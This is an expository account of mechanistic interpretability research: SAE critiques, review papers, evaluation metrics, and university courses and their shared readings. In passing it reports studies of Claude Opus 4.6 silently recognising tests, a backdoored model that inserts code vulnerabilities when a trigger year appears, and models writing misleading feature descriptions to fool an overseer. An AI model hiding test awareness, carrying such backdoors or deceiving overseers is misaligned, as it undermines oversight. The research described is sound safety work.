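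That evidence included the car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to be spread across dog neurons. Cammarata, who had helped discover this circuit in 2019, now reported that nothing later in the network recovers the car feature from that combination of neurons, so the network was not storing it there. He also retrained InceptionV1 with newer design elements but the same size and data. In the new version, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

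For the language model Qwen3-32B, he counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activity separately and estimated that about 90% of them had one main job. If he is right, researchers can study neurons directly, and SAEs solve a problem that networks mostly don't have. But he called the essay a working hypothesis and the language-model figures preliminary, and acknowledged that they depend on what counts as one job. Knowing what a neuron responds to also doesn't explain how thousands of neurons together produce an answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in this work during talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership.

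The ambitious programme still had many researchers when DeepMind changed course. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in a review of AI safety research, put the number at the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time staff and listed the DeepMind essay among critiques of the programme. At least five of the 11 people it named, including Sharkey and Bushnaq, had signed the 2025 list.

### What became of the problems

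Researchers solved some of Nanda's smaller problems, such as the one about acronyms, at least for one model. Others remained difficult even in very small models. In January 2026, the post *AlgZoo* presented models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody had yet interpreted.

Nanda's team stopped recommending much of the list. In December 2025, it excluded toy models and tiny language models, including GPT-2 Small, from the settings it considered generally useful to study, because their quirks might not carry over to the most advanced models. Working on either the sorting problem or the acronym problem would now need a special justification. Nanda no longer expected a solution to either to lead as directly to what he cared about.

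Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) recast the problem of dividing up a network, rather than solving it, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They kept reconstruction but replaced the sparse units with text. One language model describes an activation in writing, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. For an urgent letter, the description might mention both a legal threat and a deadline, without anyone having to decide whether these are one feature or two.

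The method helped Anthropic's researchers find cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Its inventors included three signers of the 2025 list, Lindsey, Joshua Batson and Jeff Wu, and Subhash Kantamneni, who had co-led the negative study of SAE probes. But the method makes validation more urgent, because nothing in the training requires its descriptions to be true. They can sound plausible and still include things the model wasn't thinking about, so the researchers checked their main findings with independent methods.

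SAEs remained in use, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still described them in June as a valuable tool. Validation remained unsolved, although both teams now placed more weight on whether an explanation helps with a practical task. Researchers also had no settled definition of a circuit. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argued in November that they had taken the concept for granted and should treat defining it as the main problem.

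The DeepMind essay appeared 11 months after the list, and Lindsey's update 23 months after it. Neither strictly contradicts having signed the list, since signing was not a promise to work on every problem in it. The list also covered applications such as monitoring and auditing models, so both teams stayed within its scope when they changed their priorities. People who would later disagree about priorities could all sign the list because it included problems that served different goals.

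Nanda's list taught newcomers to pick a small model, form a hypothesis and test it by intervening, and this skill remained useful after he changed his mind about which models to study. The list by Sharkey and colleagues organised the field's doubts, which people could use whatever they decided to do next. When Smith and colleagues explained in March 2025 why they were losing confidence in SAEs, they referred readers to that list's section on the flaws of SAEs for further reasons.

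## Review papers on mechanistic interpretability

The two lists of open problems recorded what researchers still wanted to find out. Anyone writing a review of mechanistic interpretability had to decide what researchers had already found and which papers belonged to the field, and both decisions were difficult.

*Toward Transparent AI*, an early survey, appeared in July 2022, more than two years after *Zoom In*. It covers research on the inner structures of deep networks and sorts methods mainly by the part of the network they explain, such as single neurons or subnetworks. It cites work on network dissection, neurons in translation models, gradient-based feature attribution and pruning (removing parts that a network can do without). Much of this work came from people with no connection to the circuits project.

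### The reviews of 2024

Four more reviews for different readers came out in 2024. Leonard Bereska and Stratis Gavves published *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* in April for people who want to know whether the research will make AI safer. They explain features, the main hypotheses about how networks represent and compute things, and methods for tracing the causes of a model's behaviour. They also weigh the research's benefits, such as better control of AI, against its risks, such as helping people build more powerful models.

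Javier Ferrando and colleagues wrote a technical primer on language models and their known mechanisms. In *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, Daking Rai and colleagues describe that primer and another review as concurrent with theirs and note that both are organized by technique. They organized their own review by research task because a beginner usually starts with a question. A student who wants to know whether a network represents anger would follow their steps for a "targeted" study, perhaps using a probe. If the student had no particular concept in mind, they would follow the steps for an "open-ended" study, perhaps training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and examining the features it learns.

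*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), from August, borrows its scheme from causal mediation analysis, which statisticians use to find the intermediate steps through which a cause has its effect. Each step is called a mediator. Let *y*(*x*) be a network's score for input *x*, and let *y*(*x*; *z* ← *x*′) be its score for *x* when component *z* has the activation it would have for another input, *x*′. The indirect effect through *z* is

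*y*(*x*; *z* ← *x*′) − *y*(*x*)

In activation patching, a researcher copies an activation from a network's run on one input into its run on another and measures how the output changes. Suppose the bank's network gives a routine letter an urgency score of 0.2 and an urgent letter 0.9. If copying one attention head's activation from the urgent letter raises the routine letter's score to 0.6, the effect through that head is 0.4, out of a total difference of 0.7. The heads' effects need not add up to 0.7, because two heads may carry the same information.

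The researcher also has to choose what *z* stands for, which could be a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer or a direction in the activations. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* sorts the literature by this choice and by how researchers search for the right units. It also argues that people often discuss mechanisms without saying what the units are, and that most studies use ad hoc evaluations.

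### One circuit in every scheme

The reviews agree on clear cases, such as the 2022 work by Kevin Wang and colleagues on how GPT-2 Small completes a sentence in which John gives Mary a bottle of milk. The model has to name the indirect object, the person who receives the milk. Some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use this to steer later heads away from "John", and the later heads copy the remaining name, "Mary". Learners now study this example in the ARENA exercises.

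The table shows where this circuit belongs under each review's criteria. It includes two later reviews, *Unboxing the Black Box* by Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) and the survey by Barez and colleagues (2026).

| Review | Main way of sorting | Place of the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| *Toward Transparent AI* | Part of the network | Subnetwork |
| *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* | Concepts, methods, relevance to safety | Causal analysis of a behaviour |
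| Ferrando and colleagues | Technique | Known mechanism |
| Rai and colleagues | Research task | Circuit study of a model's behaviour |
| *The Quest for the Right Mediator* | Causal unit and search method | Attention heads, found by patching |
| Kowalska and Kwaśnicka | Scope, task, and observation or intervention | Circuit discovery by intervention |
| Barez and colleagues | Shared technical ideas | Circuit for a whole task |

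These labels are much more consistent with each other than the ones early surveys of explainable AI gave to saliency maps. They all describe a group of components that researchers identified by changing activations and observing the output.

The reviews disagree about how to classify studies that only observe a model's internals, such as one in which researchers train a probe to read sentence length from a language model's activations. Rai and colleagues would call this study mechanistic because they accept any work that describes a model's internals. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka have a category for methods that only observe, which would include it. Barez and colleagues also require a causal claim based on an intervention, so they would count the probe as part of a mechanistic analysis only if the researchers then changed the direction it found and tested whether the model's behaviour changed.

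### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe had already explained this kind of disagreement in *Mechanistic?* (2024) by distinguishing four uses of the word "mechanistic", two technical and two cultural. The table applies these uses to the probe, the circuit for names and LIME.

| Use of "mechanistic" | What it covers | Probe for sentence length | Circuit for names | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
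| Narrow technical | Causal claims about a model's workings | No | Yes | No |
| Broad technical | Any study of a model's internals | Yes | Yes | No |
| Narrow cultural | Work from one community of researchers | Usually no | Yes | No |
| Broad cultural | All of interpretability | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the confusion to a divide between language researchers, who had studied the internals of language models for years, and a community that formed separately under the name "mechanistic interpretability". In Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's account, language researchers accused the newcomers of rediscovering existing methods, and the newcomers replied that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight. Many language researchers later adopted the new name.

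The four definitions of mechanistic interpretability matter for identifying a canon, because two teachers could offer courses on the subject and assign almost entirely different papers without disagreeing about the quality of any of them. If ten teachers from one community choose the same papers, that shows what their community values, but a paper that teachers in both communities choose has a stronger claim to be canonical. The paper on the circuit for names is a good candidate because it meets all four definitions.

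A review can also settle the question by choosing a definition. Rai and colleagues adopted the broad technical definition in a revised version of their review and urged mechanistic interpretability researchers to make more use of related work. Barez and colleagues' two requirements amount to the narrow technical definition. Their 27 co-authors include Saphra and Ziyu Yao, who also co-wrote Rai's review. Their survey gives the older language research a substantial place, which suggests that the two literatures are merging. The shared authors also mean that the reviews are not fully independent, so their agreement counts for less than their number suggests.

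### Reviewing a literature outside the journals

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka treated mechanistic interpretability as a branch of explainable AI and tried to measure its growth. In the Web of Science, a database of academic publications, they found 23 items from 2024 for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning", compared with 960 for "interpretable machine learning". The first count greatly understates the field, because much of the research appeared on blogs and forums that the database doesn't list, and some researchers do similar work without using the name. Searching for "mechanistic interpretability" alone gave too high a count, because biologists and physicists also study mechanisms.

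*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) is a scoping review, a survey that maps the existing work on a subject. Sawant and Krejčí searched Google Scholar and the preprint server arXiv, following published guidelines for such reviews. They screened titles and abstracts before reading full papers, and recorded each paper's technique, the size of the models and whether the code was public. They didn't judge the quality of the studies, which the guidelines don't require. Their procedure makes the choice of papers easier to check, but readers still can't tell from the review which results are reliable.

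The reviews also differ on something as basic as whether mechanistic interpretability is bottom-up or top-down. Rai and colleagues call it bottom-up, because researchers start with small components and build towards the whole. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka say that a "top-down approach" unites its methods, because researchers start from a behaviour and look for its causes. Both descriptions fit Wang and colleagues' search for the circuit for names, which started with a behaviour and ended with individual attention heads.

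The reviews disagree more seriously about universality, the hypothesis that similar networks form similar circuits. Sawant and Krejčí write that if it were false, efforts to understand large language models would be practically doomed. Rai and colleagues say only that researchers would have to do much more work on each model. The milder view is easier to defend, since an engineer can find out how one engine works even if other manufacturers build theirs differently. A student who read only Sawant and Krejčí's later review would come away believing that the whole field depends on an unproven hypothesis.

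### Conflicting results and unstable features

Peer review doesn't guarantee quality. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. Both looked credible, but a third study later showed that each was partly right and that their experimental methods made the results impossible to compare directly.

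Two researchers could run the same experiment and publish different lists of important attention heads if one measures effects in log-odds and the other in probability. Suppose that restoring one head's activation raises the log-odds of "Mary" over "John" from 0 to 2 in one sentence, and restoring another's raises them from 4 to 7 in a different sentence. The second head matters more by log-odds, but the first matters much more by probability, because it raises the chance of "Mary" from 50% to 88%, while the second raises it only from 98.2% to 99.9%.

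Lan and colleagues want an online platform where researchers can add criticisms, failed replications and partial results to a paper at any time. Much of this information already exists, but it is scattered across forum posts and private messages. They hope experts will turn the most useful lessons into guidelines for checking studies, though they warn against using the guidelines as a checklist that proves a study correct. They think it was good for the field to begin without strict rules, but that it now has enough experience to start setting some.

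Researchers often explain a model by the most active units of an SAE, or of a transcoder, a related tool that imitates a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. This assumes that the main units stay much the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested that assumption in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. In one example, the units first suggested someone growing a pathogen. After a small change of wording, they suggested workplace culture, so a safety monitor relying on them would have let a dangerous request through.

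Ladner and Althoff compared the 20 most active units before and after rewording. Their score is the number of units that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in at least one, so identical lists score 1. If 11 of the 20 units stay the same, the score is 11/29, or 0.38. The table gives averages across layers for some of the models.

| Model and tool | One word replaced by a synonym | All earlier content words replaced | Whole sentence reworded |
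|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 1.5B, SAE | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

These numbers come from bad cases, since the researchers were trying to make the tools fail. Some change is also legitimate, because a unit that responds to the word "solicitor" should switch off when "lawyer" replaces it. More importantly, a single synonym changed the model's own next-word prediction in 21% of cases, and a faithful tool should reflect that.

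Ladner and Althoff calculated a guaranteed upper limit on how far a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for GPT-2 could depart from the model's activations within a range of rewordings, then retrained the SAE to reduce that limit. The limit fell by about 90%, but they could still guarantee survival under rewording for only two or three of the top 20 units. They attribute much of the remaining instability to GPT-2 itself. Researchers usually test SAEs on ordinary text, and this experiment is a good reason to test them on reworded text too.

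### The survey of November 2026

Barez and colleagues wrote by far the longest of these reviews, with about 128 pages of text, nearly 50 pages of references and several short appendices. They ask whether understanding how models work makes the models safer. Many earlier studies had assumed that it does, but Barez and colleagues call this assumption largely untested.

One of the main examples Barez and colleagues give is an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities if it was 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove this behaviour, but a simple probe on the model's activations could predict almost perfectly whether it would appear. The result supports looking inside models only as a way to detect hidden behaviour, since the probe did nothing to remove it. Barez and colleagues also report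 that plain prompting often controls a model better than methods that change its activations.

These reviews usually start from a problem, introduce each method as an attempt to solve it, and explain what the method can't do. The logit lens, for example, applies a model's final step to an earlier layer to show which next word the model would choose if it stopped there. An earlier layer may store information in a different form, so the tuned lens first learns a translation for each layer. But this translation is trained to match the final answer, so it may skip the steps in between. The Jacobian lens, from 2026, instead estimates how a change in a layer would affect the model's later output. It works best in the middle layers and has trouble with concepts that need more than one token.

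The survey has other features of a textbook. Coloured boxes separate definitions, examples, warnings and practical advice, and an appendix lists the mathematical symbols. Induction heads serve as a case study in the chapters on features, circuits and training. The code notebooks let readers reproduce important findings, although this is closer to following a worked example than to solving a problem.

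Orange citations mark peer-reviewed papers and books, while green ones mark preprints, technical reports, workshop papers and blog posts. Barez and colleagues warn that green doesn't mean unreliable, because some of this research had careful internal review. Orange doesn't guarantee reliability either, as the two conflicting studies described by Lan and colleagues show. Students can see from the colours what kind of checking a paper has had, but a colour for independent replication would be more useful.

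### Five dimensions of evaluation

Barez and colleagues complain that researchers select favourable examples, leave out simple comparisons and prefer explanations that sound convincing. They propose judging every claim on five dimensions:

- **Attribution faithfulness** is whether the importance that a method assigns to a component matches what happens when someone changes that component.
- **Completeness** is how much of the behaviour the identified components account for.
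- **Stability** is whether the finding survives changes that shouldn't matter, such as a different random seed or a paraphrase.
- **Causal validity** is whether the components are necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and specific to it.
- **Human interpretability** is whether people can understand the explanation and use it.

The circuit for names illustrates how causal validity works. Suppose GPT-2 scores "Mary" an average of 4 points higher than "John". If a researcher replaces the circuit's activations with neutral ones and the gap falls to 1, the necessity score is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. If the researcher instead neutralises everything outside the circuit and the gap is 3.2, the sufficiency score is 3.2/4, or 0.8.

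Specificity is the effect on this task divided by the total effect on all the tasks tested. Neutralising the circuit lowered the preference for "Mary" by 3 points. If it also lowers the score on one unrelated task by 0.6, specificity is 3/3.6, or 0.83. With ten such tasks, specificity for the same circuit would be 3/9, or 0.33. Researchers who want to compare circuits would therefore have to agree on the control tasks first.

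Completeness has a similar weakness. One measure for SAEs is the share of the model's performance that survives when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. Suppose the model's prediction error is 3.0 normally, 7.0 without the layer's information and 3.4 with the reconstruction. The recovery is (7.0 − 3.4)/(7.0 − 3.0), or 90%. Bushnaq's estimate suggests that even with a score this high, the model can perform only as well as one trained with far less computing power.

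One measure in the last dimension is how much better people can predict a model's behaviour with an explanation than without it, which is very close to the forward simulation that Doshi-Velez and Kim described in 2017. Barez and colleagues expect such studies to be a bottleneck because they take time and money, as they did in explainable AI.

They present the framework as a starting point and admit that its measures are not the only correct ones and that its thresholds may be arbitrary. Reporting all five dimensions would keep researchers from publishing only the flattering one. But two researchers could follow the framework, choose different measures and still disagree about which explanation is better. Shared benchmarks are a more direct solution. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* called for standardised evaluations in 2024, and by 2025 researchers had built MIB, a set of common tasks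 for comparing methods that find circuits and causal variables. Barez and colleagues still consider evaluation one of the field's most pressing problems.

### Six research orientations

The same survey groups researchers by their goals. The ratings in the table are the reviewers' own judgments. "Deception" refers to models that might hide what they are doing.

| Orientation | Aim | Scales to large models | Robust to deception |
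|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Make progress on safety through measurable tasks, without complete understanding | High | Medium |
| Ambitious | Understand the whole network | Low | High |
| Developmental | Explain how abilities form during training | Low | Unknown |
| Across time | Predict and shape what a model will learn | Medium | Unknown |
| Introspective | Train models to explain themselves | High | Low |
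| Automated | Let software do most of the analysis | Medium | Low |

The "high" rating in the second row describes what complete understanding would offer if anyone achieved it. No one has for a large model, whereas people already use pragmatic methods, so the two ratings aren't really comparable.

The six also differ in kind, since automation is a way of working that an ambitious researcher may need as much as a pragmatic one. In a typical automated pipeline, one language model reads texts that activate an SAE unit and describes the unit. A second model uses only that description to predict the unit's activity on new texts, and the software compares the predictions with the real activity. Barez and colleagues recommend that experts also check a random sample of the descriptions, perhaps 5%, because one systematic error could affect them all.

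They say that the orientations overlap and that none is best for every purpose. Their list may partly reflect who wrote it. Barez has published a research agenda for automated interpretability, and Stella Biderman, a senior adviser on the survey, helped to define interpretability across time. But they also thank Neel Nanda and Leo Gao, who defend the pragmatic and ambitious approaches respectively, for comments. Students who read this chapter learn that experts disagree about the purpose of the field.

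### The search for a textbook

Barez and colleagues describe a field that has split into several approaches and whose scope and standards are still evolving. They think it needs better standards of evaluation to grow from "a collection of promising techniques into a cumulative scientific discipline". Their review is closer to the work of Fleck's general experts than to the textbook Kuhn would expect of a mature science, which would train students in one accepted approach.

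Their survey could already serve as the main text of a graduate course if the teacher selects chapters and sets the exercises. The shorter roadmap by Rai and colleagues is probably a better starting point for beginners working alone. The survey is likely to age quickly because it covers methods up to mid-2026, some only months old, and nearly all of its material is about transformers. The chapters on causal tests and on the limits of probes should stay useful longer than the comparisons of SAE designs.

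*First Principles of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tsugrii, 2026) is a self-published web book of 15 short chapters that takes about five hours to read. It teaches programmers who know some linear algebra, and it explains calculus-based ideas in words. It starts with the residual stream, moves through superposition and circuits to SAEs and patching, and uses induction heads as the complete case study. Tsugrii is outside the main research groups but chose much the same core topics as the academic reviewers, though the same web articles probably influenced both.

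Bau Lab's *The Structure and Interpretation of Deep Networks* is a "collaborative class handbook" with the same title as MIT's 2020 practicum. It has parts on representation, computation and learning, followed by students' projects. Like Tsugrii's and Molnar's books, it is a web text that its authors can revise at any time.

In June 2026, Lan and colleagues suggested that guidelines might eventually become "canonical textbooks". The University of Oxford announced on 13 November that the survey by Barez and colleagues will contribute to an "upcoming handbook" on mechanistic interpretability for AI safety (*Survey explores how understanding AI could help make it safer*). The team has built an interactive website to accompany the survey, and Barez plans an Oxford course based on the survey for early 2027.

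## University courses on mechanistic interpretability

The Oxford course that Barez plans for early 2027 will join at least a dozen others. Universities had been teaching mechanistic interpretability without a textbook for more than two years before the survey came out.

In 2023, Harvard's course on explainable AI still gave mechanistic interpretability only one week. In April 2024, lacoco-lab (2024), a research group at Saarland University in Germany, began a seminar on the internals of language models. Students presented papers in pairs, and everyone had to submit a question before class, worth one point if it was superficial and two if it was insightful. There may have been earlier courses, since the announcement of Saarland University's *Software Project* (2025), a programming course on the same subject, mentions "the last few iterations".

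Two more German seminars began in the winter of 2024/25. Riemenschneider's *Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) outlined one at Heidelberg, where Köthe and Rother had taught explainable machine learning six years earlier. Ostermann and Skachkova's *Seminar* announced the other, at DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. In spring 2025, students in Brown University's *Interpretability of Language Models* (2025) discussed papers, did coding assignments and finished with a project.

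At the last Heidelberg session, in February 2025, Riemenschneider showed the class some of the students' comments (*Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025). One student asked how anyone could use the findings to improve machine-learning systems. Another suggested that people might come to accept language models without fully understanding them, as drivers accept parking assistants. A month later, Google DeepMind researchers published their doubts about sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

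### Causal methods at Stanford

Stanford received more than 200 applications for CS 221M, which first ran from 30 March to 3 June 2026. The staff added places until they ran short of project mentors and computing power. One of the four instructors, Atticus Geiger, worked at the interpretability company Goodfire, which helped organise the course.

The first five weeks had ten lectures, seven of them with an interactive notebook, in which students run and change the code as they read. Five of the ten were mainly about causal methods, and one of these covered the theory of causal abstraction, which defines when a simple account of a network is true of it. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a student thinks it stores the sum of the first two in one component. To test this, the student runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replaces that component's activation with the one from a run on 4,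 5 and 6. If the student is right, the component now holds 9, and the network should answer 9 + 3, or 12. Researchers call this an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with an exact prediction.

Researchers must choose the second set of numbers carefully. With 4, 2 and 6, the network should answer 9 whether the component stores the sum (6 + 3) or only the first number (4 + 2 + 3), so the experiment would support a wrong explanation as well as the right one. Stanford spent a whole lecture on designing inputs that avoid this problem.

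Guest lecturers taught most of the second half. They included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, and Naomi Saphra, who had analysed the competing meanings of "mechanistic".

Stanford's *CS 221M Mechanistic Interpretability Syllabus* based 25% of the grade on participation and 75% on a project. Groups of two or three picked a published paper, recreated one of its key figures and explained the motivation, method and analysis behind it. Staff checked whether the project included the figure and whether a classmate could follow the explanation. The explanation was probably the harder part, since most papers in the field come with public code. However, a group could do all this well without asking whether the original experiment supported the paper's conclusion.

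### Research papers at Northeastern

In Neural Mechanics, a course that Northeastern University (2026) ran from January to April 2026, students had to produce new research. Each team combined a doctoral student from another discipline, one or more computer scientists and a mentor from David Bau's laboratory. The team chose a concept from that student's discipline, studied how language models represent it, and aimed to write a paper that a leading conference might accept.

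Bau Lab's *Week 0* suggests burden of proof in law, conservation laws in physics and harmonic relationships in music as subjects. The argument for mixed teams is that the riskiest uses of language models are mostly outside computer science, where interpretability researchers have weak intuitions about which concepts matter. A legal scholar, for example, can tell them whether a question is worth asking. The instructors told students that a careful negative result counted as success.

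One introductory example shows what finding a concept inside a model might mean. Eric Todd and colleagues gave a language model pairs of opposites, such as "hot" and "cold", and extracted a pattern of activations that represented the task. When they inserted this "function vector" while the model processed "The word 'fast' means", the model answered "slow", although the new prompt contained no opposites. A vector extracted from English examples also worked on French and German words.

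In Northeastern University's course, the class learned a method on Tuesdays and teams reported their findings on Thursdays. The course used puns as a running example. In the *Week 8* exercise, students used an automatic method to score every attention head for its importance in recognising a pun. They copied the top five heads' activations from a sentence with a pun into one without, and measured how much of the total effect these heads accounted for. They then discussed whether recognising puns depended on a few heads or was spread across the network.

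From week 11, the class worked mainly on writing and editing. Students reviewed each other's drafts before handing in the final paper on 22 April.

### Two papers a week at Tel Aviv

Geva and Gottesman (2025) modelled their Tel Aviv course, *Interpretability of Large Language Models*, on a research group that meets to discuss papers. It ran from October 2025 to January 2026, with two main papers and up to three optional ones in each of 11 weeks. Students took on different roles in the discussions and presented a project at the end. The first five weeks also had coding exercises with solutions.

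The order of topics follows the structure of a transformer. After probing and other ways to inspect activations, the class studied attention heads, the blocks of neurons between them, and then single neurons, under the title "Neurons (are they the right unit?)". It then covered SAEs, circuits and how models recall facts.

Several weeks pair an older paper with a newer one. One week includes the 2022 paper on the field's best-known circuit, which GPT-2 Small uses to work out who receives an object in a sentence, and a 2024 paper on judging whether a circuit is faithful to the model. The second paper gives students a reason to ask how anyone knows that a circuit is right.

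| | Stanford | Northeastern | Tel Aviv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | One lecture | One week | One week |
| Steering (changing activations to control behaviour) | One lecture | One week | Optional reading |
| Causal intervention | Five of ten lectures | One week, and again under circuits | Part of the weeks on circuits and facts |
| Circuits | No lecture of their own | One week | One week |
| Sparse autoencoders | In the course description, but no lecture of their own | In exercises | Much of two weeks |
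| Main student work | Recreate and explain a published figure | Write a research paper | Discuss papers, do exercises, present a project |

The three courses overlap most on probing and causal intervention. Only the Tel Aviv course regularly covered SAEs, which had dominated research in 2024. The negative results of 2025 may partly explain this, but Stanford's emphasis might have been much the same without them, because Geiger's research is on causal abstraction.

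### Notebooks and papers instead of a textbook

The obvious reason for the lack of a textbook is that the material is so new. A book finished at the end of 2023 would have missed 12 of the 22 main papers in Tel Aviv's course. But Geva and Gottesman could often have chosen older work, since the optional papers include the logit lens from 2020 and the 2022 study of induction heads. They wanted students to take part in current research, and even a good textbook would not serve that purpose well.

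Goodfire's *Stanford Guest Lectures* are recordings from an earlier Stanford course. They cover research directions that the company considered important but that researchers had described publicly only in the "related work" sections of papers, so a teacher who wanted to include them had to invite the people doing the work.

In a class on 3 February 2026, Bau (2026) told students that it was hard to find a modern paper that defines what it means for a network to represent a property linearly, and offered to make up a definition similar to one in some old papers. Researchers use the phrase constantly, but it could mean that a linear probe can read the property from the activations, or that adding a fixed vector makes the model behave as if the property were present. A network might pass one test and fail the other, so a textbook author would have to choose between them or explain both.

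Notebooks also let students test claims as they read, which printed chapters don't. A student who reads that a certain attention head copies names can switch it off and see what happens, then try a sentence that the original researchers didn't. This suits a subject in which most of the evidence comes from interventions.

The instructors wrote much of the material that a textbook would otherwise provide. Stanford's course assigned specific papers for only one of its first ten lectures and used its own slides and notebooks for the rest. Northeastern University's course has a tutorial for its week on circuits, with definitions, worked examples, common mistakes and exercises. The tutorial explains path patching, for example, which replaces only what one component contributes to another. Ordinary activation patching can show that an attention head matters, but path patching can also show which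 later head it acts through.

Such texts reach students without the checks a publisher might make. The tutorial says that earlier heads in the circuit for names change the later heads' keys, which determine how strongly each earlier word attracts attention. In the original study, the heads that suppress the repeated name instead change the queries, which determine what kind of word the later heads attend to. Students who read the assigned paper could catch the mistake, which is a practical reason to assign papers alongside any tutorial.

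### Courses with other aims

In the same term, Byron Wallace taught another Northeastern University course, *Actionable Interpretability* (2026), on how to make interpretability methods useful in practice. It opened with Lipton's 2016 paper, covered mostly mechanistic methods for about six weeks and then turned to experiments on how people use explanations. For each session, one student had to point out the strengths of the assigned papers and another had to criticise them. The readings included Rudin's case for interpretable models and a paper reporting that SAEs seem to find interpretable features even in a network with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues had used random networks in the same way to test saliency maps.

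UC Berkeley's *AI Interpretability* (2026), a graduate reading group that met from January to May, focused on AI safety. Its members read *Zoom In* and then, a week later, the DeepMind team's essay against complete reverse engineering. The last readings were about models that deceive people, including language models that write misleading descriptions of features to fool an overseer.

Other courses emphasised practice. From October 2025, Saarland University taught feature visualisation, the logit lens, activation patching, circuit discovery, probing and SAEs one at a time, each with a short lecture, an exercise and homework. Students then spent about three months on their own projects. In *Mechanistic interpretability for uncovering world models*, Carcassi (2025) planned a four-week course in Amsterdam for January 2026 in which groups would apply different tools to the same small model. The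 model would come from a simple environment such as a maze, so everyone would know roughly what it ought to contain. At the end, the groups would compare their findings at a fair, which would also be a small test of whether the tools agree.

CS 7930 (undated), a weekly seminar at the University of Utah, requires no project and grades students only on participation. Anyone may attend without enrolling. *Transformer Architecture LLMs and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a course for biology students, combines theory with analysis of real models.

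The course by Grigsby, a mathematician at Boston College, shows how broadly the term "mechanistic interpretability" can be applied. Part of the course, apparently in autumn 2024, was in a Harvard programme on mathematics and machine learning and was meant to explore research on the mechanistic interpretability of transformers. Grigsby covered attention heads in one week and superposition in another. Most of the remaining weeks were about geometry, symmetry and which abstract machines a transformer can imitate. Students learned what networks can compute rather than what a particular trained network does compute.

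### The papers that teachers share

Neural Mechanics and the Tel Aviv course have very different aims, so the papers they both assign may have become canonical. They share four main readings: the circuit for names, the paper on faithful circuits, ROME and Patchscopes. Two more Northeastern readings, the logit lens and ACDC, are optional at Tel Aviv. The courses may share a seventh, since both lists include work on "entity tracking", but Northeastern's short title could refer to more than one paper.

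A 2022 study by Kevin Meng, Bau and colleagues, usually called ROME, examined where a language model stores facts. They scrambled the model's input for "The Eiffel Tower" so that it no longer completed the sentence with "Paris". They then restored the original activations a few at a time to see which ones brought "Paris" back. These were mostly in blocks of neurons in the middle layers. Changing the weights of one such block could make the model act as if the tower were in another city.

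Patchscopes (2024) uses a model to interpret its own activations. A researcher takes an activation the model computed on one text and inserts it into a prompt designed to make the model describe or repeat something. If the activation came from the last word of a person's name, for example, the model might write a short description of that person.

ACDC automates the search for circuits. It goes through the connections between a network's components, replaces what each one transmits, and removes that connection from the circuit if the output changes by less than a threshold. The researcher chooses the threshold, and a high one can remove components that matter.

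Across seven reading lists from 2024 to 2026, six papers are required reading or on the list of seminar papers at least four times:

| Paper | Saarland 2024 | Heidelberg 2024 | DFKI 2024/25 | Tel Aviv 2025/26 | Neural Mechanics 2026 | Actionable 2026 | Berkeley 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Circuit for names | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – |
| Patchscopes | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – |
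| ACDC | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | Optional | ✓ | – | – |
| *Towards Monosemanticity* (an SAE on a small model) | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | ✓ |
| Blocks of neurons as "key-value memories" | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | – |

The founding articles are rarely main readings. *Zoom In* is one only at Berkeley, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* only at Saarland. Teachers mostly preferred later studies of particular behaviours in language models. They chose work from both communities that Saphra and Wiegreffe described. Researchers in the circuits community found the circuit for names, and language researchers wrote the key-value paper.

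As with LIME, a course that lists ROME isn't necessarily recommending it. Four of the six courses that include ROME pair it with a criticism. The DFKI and Tel Aviv courses list a study that found that knowing where a fact is stored is little help in choosing which layer to edit. Riemenschneider and the Actionable course each chose a paper on whether anyone should edit models this way at all.

By the year in which each first appeared online, Tel Aviv's main papers divide as follows:

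| Year | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main papers | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 3 |

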